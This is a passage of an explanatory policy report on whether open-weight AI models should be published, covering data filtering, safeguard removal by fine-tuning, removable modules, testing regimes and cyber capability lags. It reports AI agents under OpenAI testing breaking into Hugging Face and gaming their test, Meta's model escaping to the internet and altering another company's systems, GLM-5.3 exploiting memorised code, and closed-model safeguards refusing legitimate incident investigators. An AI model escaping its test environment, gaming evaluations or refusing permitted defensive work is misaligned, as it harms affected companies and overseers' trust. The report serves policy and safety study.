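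The researchers tested the models' knowledge of biology that is not dangerous in itself but is closely related to dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the test, and they showed no apparent loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards. Training on unrelated text didn't weaken this resistance, although it quickly undid the other models' safeguards.

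This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive release, but it comes from small models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many weights. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a serious attacker could retrain for much longer.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance in a scientific paper. Another kind of safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences withstood every attack the researchers tried. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper might not need much help from the model. That is more reassuring for facts that are easy to look up than for a model that can explain and combine difficult material.

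Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. It doesn't durably stop a model from producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests, because those don't depend on specialised knowledge. It may not suit cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

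Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the model's safeguards and tried to find out how dangerous it would then be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing power. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

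Wallace and colleagues produced a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused a harmful request and kept its other abilities. But even their most capable versions were weaker overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, that level means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests from SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, the two were about equal. Without hints, the altered model completed none of the attacks on simulated computer networks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal safety group agreed that the model had not reached "High" in either area.

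OpenAI's decision therefore relied on the model's limited abilities, since its safeguards would not last. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release. A model well above the "High" level could not pass the same test on the basis of limited abilities.

The study's results are less encouraging about filtering than those of *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two results are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything relevant, while half of a large dataset may still be enough to learn from. A developer's claim that it filtered its data therefore means little unless the developer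 also says how much it removed.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might get more out of the model, since they had limited specialist data and gave it fairly simple tools. This is more serious because OpenAI cannot recall the weights. It tested gpt-oss against the methods of 2025, and people will still be able to attack the same weights with whatever methods they have in 2030. The researchers thought the release added little risk beyond existing open models, but warned that a series of such releases could reach dangerous levels even if no single one added much risk.

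Even so, the test was unusually careful. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harmful uses before release.

### Modules that a developer can remove

With ordinary filtering, a developer that wants one model for vetted virologists and a safer one for everybody else has to train both. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a cheaper method called GRAM at the technology company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. Amodei mentioned this work in his July statement as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. It works as follows:

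1. The developer adds small modules throughout the network, with a separate set for each sensitive subject.
2. When the model trains on virology, the virology modules always learn from the text, but the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the modules.
3. When the model trains on ordinary text, the shared part always learns. Sometimes a randomly chosen set of modules is active too, so that the shared part learns to work with or without them.
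4. Before publishing the weights, the developer deletes the virology modules. It can keep the full model on its own servers.

Somebody who downloads the published version can't switch the virology modules back on, because the file doesn't contain them.

Roland and colleagues tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, with models of up to 5 billion weights. Deleting a set of modules removed a model's knowledge of a subject about as well as leaving that subject out of the training data. One training run produced five versions of a model, which would have taken five runs with filtered data.

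GRAM removed more knowledge than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject. They measured what a model still knew about a deleted subject by finding how far through training an ordinary model did equally well on that subject. This was 60% of the way through for GRAM and 85% for filtering. GRAM's advantage could be useful in practice, because nobody can correctly label every dangerous document on the internet, but it still left the model knowing a good deal about the deleted subject.

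The evidence that the removal lasts is much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the removed knowledge with only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect that a larger effort would partly succeed. They have not tested the method on frontier-sized models, or with the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. They also report that larger models still know more about a deleted subject than smaller ones do, although the gap between them and complete models of the same size is wider. They describe the research as preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

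A reader on the forum LessWrong asked, in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, whether future models might keep learning after release and work out the missing knowledge for themselves. If so, deleting a module would only delay the danger, and the developer could not recall the model once it became dangerous.

In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed methods for making a model reliably "unlearn" a dangerous ability as a research priority.

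### Publishing part of a model

A developer could also let people run most of a model themselves while keeping some control. Casper and colleagues discuss several ways to do this, mainly as steps towards a full release. In a split deployment, users run some of the network's layers on their own computers and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer can then watch for unexpected uses and stop the model by turning off the server.

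The model is slow because it has to contact the server repeatedly while it writes each reply. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if only a small part of the model is missing. Nobody knows how much harder reconstruction becomes with very large models.

Other proposals would tie a model to particular secure chips, or publish it in encrypted form so that it works only on inputs the developer has processed. Chip locks would need specialised hardware that many people don't have. Existing encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while even Meta's small Muse Glimmer has 30 billion.

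Better engineering might solve some of these problems but would not satisfy opponents of developer-held kill switches. The hospital in Lyon would have most of the model on its own machines, but would still lose the use of it if the developer, or the developer's government, turned off the server.

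## The middle position: let tested capability decide release

Few people in this dispute want either to ban open-weight models altogether or to let developers publish anything. Amodei opposes a ban, and the companies behind the July letter seemed to leave room for some restrictions. The middle position is that somebody should test each powerful model, and that the results should decide whether its developer may publish the weights. The proposals differ over who runs the tests, who can overrule the developer, and what to do when the results are unclear, which may happen often.

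### Anthropic's tests for the most capable models

Amodei's July statement for Anthropic outlined a testing rule in a few sentences. Developers would test open and closed models alike for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic (2026) had described a fuller procedure in June in its Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the US federal government:

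1. The rules cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.
2. The developer tests its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It publishes a summary with each major release and a broader risk report at least every six months.
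3. An independent evaluator with access to the developer's most capable models reviews the risk report and publishes its opinion.
4. A government agency checks that all this happened properly, and whether the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.
5. If something is wrong, the agency can seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

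Anthropic presents the agency's powers as options for lawmakers. One option would require the agency to go to court before using any of them.

The framework doesn't mention open-weight models, and it fits them badly. An order to limit a model already in use would work on Claude but not on downloaded copies of Muse Spark Open. A ban that lasted until the developer corrected the problem might never end, because the developer can't correct other people's copies. A bigger problem is that the evaluator reviews risk reports at intervals, so its opinion of a model could arrive after release. That opinion would still be useful for a hosted model, but it would be too late for published weights. Amodei says testing should come before release, which would fix this if lawmakers required it.

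One existing provision would help by requiring a developer to publish a new safety report when it deploys a model with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model it already offers. Publishing the weights of a hosted model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, would presumably trigger this requirement, since the published files don't include the filters on the company's servers.

The evaluators would also need to test a hosted model with its filters and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, they would need to test whatever a skilled attacker could make from the files, as OpenAI tried to do before releasing gpt-oss. Two models with identical abilities could therefore get different results under the same rule.

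The size threshold would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, and one that fine-tuned a published model to be better at hacking. Anthropic accepts that training costs may fall and suggests that lawmakers might eventually need a threshold based on capability.

OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment, so a bad evaluation would not by itself keep any weights private. The institute also found that most of what OpenAI's system needs doesn't exist yet, including the organisations that would assess the models.

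### Opening a model by degrees

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a graded system. A developer would publish a model's weights only when there was credible evidence that it could control the risks. Safety institutes, outside experts and international bodies would set the thresholds and assess the models. If the evidence wasn't good enough, the developer would withhold the weights or restrict who received them, and could try again when safeguards improved.

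They want common standards because one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In 2025 Meta published its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, and Mistral's published framework covered only the moderation of users' inputs. Models also vary widely in size, and some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. A single rule for all open-weight models would probably be far too strict for the smallest of these or too lax for the largest.

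Releasing a model in stages, as Seger and colleagues suggested, is one way to collect the evidence. A developer might start with safety researchers and the people who maintain critical software, then sell access through its own servers, and publish the weights last. Until it publishes the weights, it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Moonshot's twelve days of hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro were a very short staged release, probably too short to learn much, and the company had promised from the start to publish the weights.

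Some developers also delay release by publishing only models that are weaker than their best. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, described this as an emerging consensus among American companies. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models, and released the stronger GPT-5 two days later. Under this approach, the developer decides what to release based mainly on its experience with stronger models.

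A model's distance from the frontier doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Suppose closed models become able to break into hospital networks in January, and companies publish any model that is six months behind the frontier. By July anyone can download a model that can do the same. The delay helps only if hospitals use those six months to repair their systems and every developer with a comparable model also waits.

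### Openness by component

*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that "open" and "closed" are the wrong categories for AI systems. It divides a system into seven components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), operational control and records, and the people who do the work. Policymakers would ask how opening each component affects safety, innovation, democratic control and national security. They could then make that component more or less open through government funding and laws on liability, competition, intellectual property and trade. If tests showed that a model's weights were dangerous, that would be a reason to keep the weights closed, but not necessarily the data or the records.

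Nobel and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for relaxing its rules when a developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information about data use, without requiring transparency about the datasets. They also mention an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset. They present this as a danger of openness, but it also supports their criticism of the Act, since outsiders could hardly have found the images if the dataset had been closed.

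This approach reduces secrecy more than it reduces users' dependence on developers. A developer could publish its training data, system prompts and safety records and still keep its kill switch. Publishing them would answer many of Baker's complaints about companies that hide their mistakes, but the hospital in Lyon would still lose the model if the developer used the switch.

### Who has to prove what

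AI Frontiers argued for the opposite default. It said governments should permit powerful open models unless a model poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less burdensome means, such as banks blocking suspicious payments or suppliers controlling the materials for dangerous weapons. It also argued that the evidence for a restriction should meet a minimum level of confidence, because a frightening estimate may be little more than a guess. The benefits of open models were already large in August 2025, when developers had shared more than 140,000 derivatives of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

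The same commentary accepted that governments could, if necessary, require developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and document their decision. So all three proposals allow outside testing, but they differ on who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses when neither side can prove its case.

Özcan and colleagues' rule and the AI Frontiers rule can lead to opposite decisions from the same test. Suppose evaluators conclude that publishing a model has between a 0.1% and a 5% chance of leading to a catastrophe, and that anything above 1% is unacceptable. Under Özcan and colleagues' rule, the weights stay private because the developer has to show that the risk is under control and can't. Under the AI Frontiers rule, the developer publishes because the government has to show that the risk is unacceptable and can't do that either.

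Under Anthropic's framework, the developer has to produce the evidence, and failing to do so is a violation in itself. But one of the suggested limits on the agency would let it act only on a finding of significant risk from the developer or the evaluator, not on its own assessment. An inconclusive report probably wouldn't be enough. On this point Anthropic is closer to AI Frontiers than to Özcan and colleagues.

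AI Frontiers compared AI with speech, groceries, electricity and the web, which governments don't restrict without specific evidence of harm. The comparison is weaker for published weights, because a government that discovers a harm later can't withdraw them. If a model might help somebody cause a pandemic, the government could lack proof of the risk until the pandemic had started. It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developer for dangers of that size and on the government for smaller ones.

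However, a developer can never prove that nobody will find a catastrophic use for its model in the next ten years, so a cautious regulator could keep asking for more evidence and turn a test into a permanent ban. One remedy would be to shift the burden of proof to the government after a fixed period, such as a year. The developer could then publish unless the government had found evidence of danger.

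In August 2025, the commentary also claimed that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but by the following summer there was more reason to doubt this. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, described a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon told a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. The test did not show whether the instructions would have worked or whether they went beyond what a library could provide, which a good evaluation would have to determine.

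### Does Anthropic want a ban by another name?

Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt thinks Anthropic's position is close to a ban. The headline of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) ends with the charge that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He expects open-weight models to become basic infrastructure, as the free operating system Linux did for the internet, and thinks American restrictions would only ensure that people build on foreign models. He also considers distillation a form of learning rather than theft, and points out that Anthropic itself paid a large settlement to authors after building a library of pirated books.

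The charge goes further than Anthropic's own text supports. Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing. Developers could still publish a strong open-weight model under these rules if it passed its tests, and most small models would never need testing.

Masnick has a better case about the likely effects. Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, and that they can't build more powerful models than American companies without American chips. If he is right and his chip and distillation policies worked, the Chinese models that now lead the open-weight field would get weaker. These measures wouldn't stop American companies from publishing models such as Ergo or Muse Spark Open, but users would lose some of the best alternatives to Claude.

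Whether testing amounts to a ban depends on the pass mark, and Anthropic's phrase "significant risk of catastrophic harm" is too vague to define one. If evaluators removed an open-weight model's safeguards and failed it for even a very small risk, perhaps no frontier model would ever pass. That would be justified if the models were that dangerous, but it would also benefit developers of closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called Anthropic's position defensible in principle but observed that it also suits a well-funded company.

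### What a government could enforce

A model that fails its test is easiest to block before publication, while a known developer holds the only copy. In the United States, though, requiring permission to publish may count as a prior restraint, a restriction imposed in advance rather than a punishment afterwards, and courts are very suspicious of these. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the constitutional right to free speech probably doesn't protect model weights, but that restricting the release of open models would still be an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way. Anthropic's suggestion of fast judicial review would help, since a regulator might otherwise block a model for months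 by not deciding.

After a developer publishes a model, a government has to rely on chokepoints, places where many users depend on a few companies. Khawam argued in September that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy names two that a US ban could reach: platforms like Hugging Face, where people download models, and cloud companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where people run them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also focuses on the firms that provide access to models, but recommends dropping export controls.

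These chokepoints would work unevenly. Hugging Face can take a model down in minutes, but copies would remain on mirrors and on people's disks. A cloud company can easily stop selling access to a model it offers under its own name, but would find it much harder to notice that a customer has loaded a renamed, compressed copy onto rented machines. Inspecting what customers run would make this easier, but it would destroy much of the privacy that attracts people to open weights. A company that runs the model on its own hardware would avoid both chokepoints.

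MacCarthy answers the objection that only law-abiding people would obey a ban. He replies that people say the same about guns, and that governments also outlaw copyright infringement and child abuse images. He expects a ban to push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users wouldn't go. That would help somewhat, especially with the largest models, because even criminals would need to rent or buy expensive hardware. But copyright law hasn't made pirated films hard to find. A ban could stop thousands of businesses from building a dangerous model into their products and still do little about one well-equipped group that had already downloaded it.

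Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Lawmakers would first have to define what was banned. If they banned one file, a slightly fine-tuned copy would be legal. If they banned every derivative, hosting companies would need a way to tell which of the thousands of models they store came from the banned one. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether having a copy was a crime. According to AI Frontiers, some proposals in Congress would have criminalised downloading open models as well as uploading them. A business that had relied on the model for a year would also need time to replace it.

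Export controls on model weights are a poor substitute. Just Security points out that a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded the model, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse.

### Developers in other countries

The United States reviews some models before release, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, noted in October that the government hadn't published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered. MacCarthy had written in August that the framework apparently left out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. He thought this exclusion made no sense. During testing, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet through an outside contractor's mistake and altered another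 company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy saw no reason why doing so should excuse that version from the same tests.

Even a review that covered every American model would have no authority over Moonshot. If the company published a model in China that would have failed the review, people in Brazil or Germany could download it without breaking any American law. Just Security warned in August that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The current rankings support this, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is already stronger than Ergo. A rule that had stopped only Ergo would have kept very little from attackers.

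Testing can still be useful. A Lawfare essay calls it a fallacy to argue that the United States shouldn't regulate AI because China won't. If an American company built an open-weight model well ahead of the Chinese ones, an American test could keep a dangerous ability out of public hands until someone else released an equivalent model. The benefit depends on how long that takes.

MacCarthy would use the American market as leverage, requiring every model, foreign or domestic, to pass the same tests before anyone could offer it there. That would hurt Moonshot's paid service and stop American cloud companies from selling Kimi, but Moonshot could accept the loss and publish the model anyway. A chip-level brake such as Buterin's would cover Chinese data centres only if China agreed to install it.

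For this reason, both MacCarthy and Amodei think testing eventually has to involve China. MacCarthy points out that the two governments already cooperate against online scam centres and networks that distribute child abuse images, and he hoped that talks on AI safety due to begin in September could extend this cooperation to dangerous models. Amodei expects cooperation to be limited but thinks it may be possible on biological weapons, because a pandemic started with a Chinese model could kill people in China too.

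## Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

Testers can find out before release whether a model is good at breaking into computers. It is harder to tell whether publishing it would make people less safe, because fixing a flaw takes much the same ability as exploiting it. Zuckerberg expects that giving everyone this ability would help defenders more than attackers, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Much depends on how long defences take to install, since one that takes three years requires far more warning than one that takes three weeks.

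### What a release adds

A criminal who can't download a new model still has search engines, older hacking tools, last year's open-weight models, and closed models whose safeguards he may be able to bypass. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what these tools already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) applies this idea to intentional misuse, comparing open models with closed ones and with existing technology such as web search. Its definition doesn't cover an agent that escapes from a test on its own.

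They proposed a six-step assessment, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises roughly as follows:

1. Specify who might attack, and how.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out which defences already exist.
4. Gather evidence of how much publishing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
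6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies had not clearly assessed the added risk. The evidence was too thin to determine that risk for cyberattacks or biological weapons, although they thought it was low for automated searches for software flaws. They expected these assessments to change as models and defences improved.

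Models have improved a great deal since then. By late 2026, an open-weight model could carry out a long series of attack steps by itself, and government institutes were measuring how far it got. The evidence for the fourth step has therefore become much better, at least for hacking.

The starting point for measuring marginal risk has also moved. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was then the best open-weight model at hacking. A slightly better model released the next month would have added only the difference in risk between the two. Many such small additions can still reach a dangerous total, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge one release, but it can mislead a government deciding whether companies may keep publishing stronger models.

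The benefits of a release should also be measured against what defenders could get without it. If a closed model would have helped them equally well, publishing the weights did little for them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems and reached some of its datasets and credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to reconstruct the agents' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

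Hugging Face's staff first tried leading closed models through the developers' online interfaces. They had to submit many real attack commands, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own machines, and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days.

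Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both closed. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with its usual filters off and their refusals reduced, and the models had searched for the answers to the test.

Willison wrote that the episode was the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models makes it harder for people to secure software. The episode does show that defenders need a capable model they can count on in an emergency. No usage policy restrained the attacking agents, while safeguards meant to stop criminals delayed the people investigating them. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident.

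The episode is weaker evidence that publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers. The attacking models were closed, so a ban on open weights would not have stopped them, but one accident at OpenAI can't show how often criminals would use an open-weight model. OpenAI also has a trusted access programme that lets vetted defenders use its models for security work, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to it after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined in June, a closed model might have done the same analysis instead of refusing.

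GLM-5.2, however, let Hugging Face's staff analyse the log without sending the attack data, or the credentials it referred to, to anyone else. With OpenAI's trusted access programme, they might have had to send both to OpenAI, whose models had just broken in. They would also have had to rely on OpenAI to keep the programme open.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the companies concerned. It had engineers who could set up a large model during a crisis, and the hardware to run it. A small hospital has neither, so a published model is useful to the hospital mainly if a security firm runs the model for it.

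### How far behind open-weight models are

The capability lag is the time between a closed model first reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders who can use the best closed models can use the lag to prepare.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, made many people think the lag had nearly disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lag. Kimi K3 then came first in a ranking of how well models build the visible parts of websites, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to The Decoder, an AI news site, it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems on a mathematics test where some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind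 overall, and probably six.

Other estimates of the lag also vary with the ability measured and the method used. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* described a test of overall ability by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found the same model only five months behind on short hacking tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated an average overall lag of four months since January 2026. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind by December.

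The lag in hacking seems to be longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven behind on long attacks. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, gave the newest estimate on 16 October, for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro may not have shortened the lag, because Moonshot cut hacking data before publishing that model.

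A six-month lag can make a large difference to what an attacker can do. AISI said that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both closed models from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. It warned that its results for GLM-5.2 could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps.

### What the tests found

Kimi K3 had not made that jump in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests. One gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and asked them to build working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

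The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The institutes estimate that the full attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 steps, Kimi K3 17, and the best American models 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself if somebody gave it initial access. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately included a way through.

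Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers measured the closed models' full ability by switching off their outer safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. For a criminal, the gap between Kimi K3 and a closed model is therefore smaller than these scores suggest.

GLM-5.3 came closer to the closed models. Z.ai had trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise, and announced it on 14 August. The result worried Z.ai enough that it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

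Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the published model could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This is close to the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues asked for, because it tests what an attacker gains by using the open-weight model instead of a closed one. Anthropic sells the closed models, and a determined attacker would try more than simple tricks, so the real difference may be smaller.

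*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios in an independent test by the security company Irregular. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws in altered open-source code. It partly remembered the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so it could compare the two versions. That comparison wouldn't help it find a flaw nobody knew about, so high scores on such tests may exaggerate how well it could find flaws in unfamiliar software.

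Closed models have since moved further ahead. On 1 December 2026, the UK institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had broken through the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The network was hardened, and its designers had not deliberately built in a way to breach it. The conditions still favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

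OpenAI can monitor its customers and refuse such work, so people can't simply buy this ability. If an open-weight model matched GPT-6.2 Astra six or seven months after Astra's mid-November release, anyone with enough hardware would have the ability by May or June 2027.

### Harm so far

The best-documented harm from open-weight models is child sexual abuse material, which Casper and colleagues found people making with modified image models. Open weights fairly clearly add risk here, because a closed service could refuse to allow such modifications.

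The evidence about language models and hacking is much weaker. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen discussions on Russian-language forums about how easily GLM-5.2 could be made to help with hacking. Those discussions show interest, but not that anyone broke into a system. The same article reported that the company Graphistry recommended GLM-5.2 for security work, and Hugging Face relied on the model a few weeks later.

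Axios's August article also mentioned an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Researchers at the security company Dream said the attackers used open-source AI agents. This is closer to documented harm, but an open-source agent is a program that directs a model, and the model may be closed. To count the attack as marginal risk, investigators would also have to show that the attackers could not have done much the same with a closed model or ordinary tools.

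The small number of confirmed cases is only slightly reassuring. Hugging Face had a complete log of the attack on its systems but couldn't identify the model behind it until OpenAI came forward. A criminal gang running GLM-5.3 on rented machines would not come forward, and Z.ai would have no record of what the gang did.

### How long defenders are exposed

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and the developer immediately lets defenders use it. An open-weight model matches it some months later, and attackers can then use the ability freely. The period of greatest danger is roughly

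exposure = time defenders need − capability lag

If the answer is negative, defenders finish early and the exposure is zero. The table uses illustrative round numbers: one month for a browser that updates itself, one year for a hospital with old software, and two years for developing a vaccine and getting it to most people.

| | Time needed | Exposure with a 3-month lag | Exposure with a 6-month lag | Exposure with a 12-month lag |
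|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 1 month | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months | 0 |
| Vaccine | 24 months | 21 months | 18 months | 12 months |

Mozilla's experience with Firefox resembles the first row. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser, and Anthropic reported that Mozilla shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148. Mozilla later got access to Mythos Preview. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

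These gains support the idea that AI can help defenders more than attackers, but Mozilla made them with closed models that it could use before most attackers had anything comparable. Fasano and colleagues say the same programme, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, helped defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. This is evidence for giving defenders access first, rather than giving it to everyone at the same time.

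The head start helps only defenders who get early access. Suppose a closed model is ready in January, a similarly capable model's weights are released six months later, and a small software project needs two months to find and repair its flaws. With access in January, the project finishes four months before the release. If it has to wait until July, attackers get a capable model on the same day, and the project is exposed for the full two months. A longer lag wouldn't shorten that exposure. To justify keeping a model closed on defensive grounds, developers therefore have to give early access to many more defenders than a few large organisations.

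A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, while people who haven't installed it are still vulnerable. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). AI makes it easier to work out an attack from the fix itself. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working attacks.

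By October an open-weight model could do this too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a study in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The capability lag doesn't protect users here, because the model is already public. They are exposed from the day a fix becomes visible until they install it, which might be a few days for a browser and most of a year for a hospital.

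Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks scale favours defenders because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI called this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Both effects are real. One fix from Mozilla protects a huge number of people who update automatically, but it does little for an organisation whose old equipment nobody maintains.

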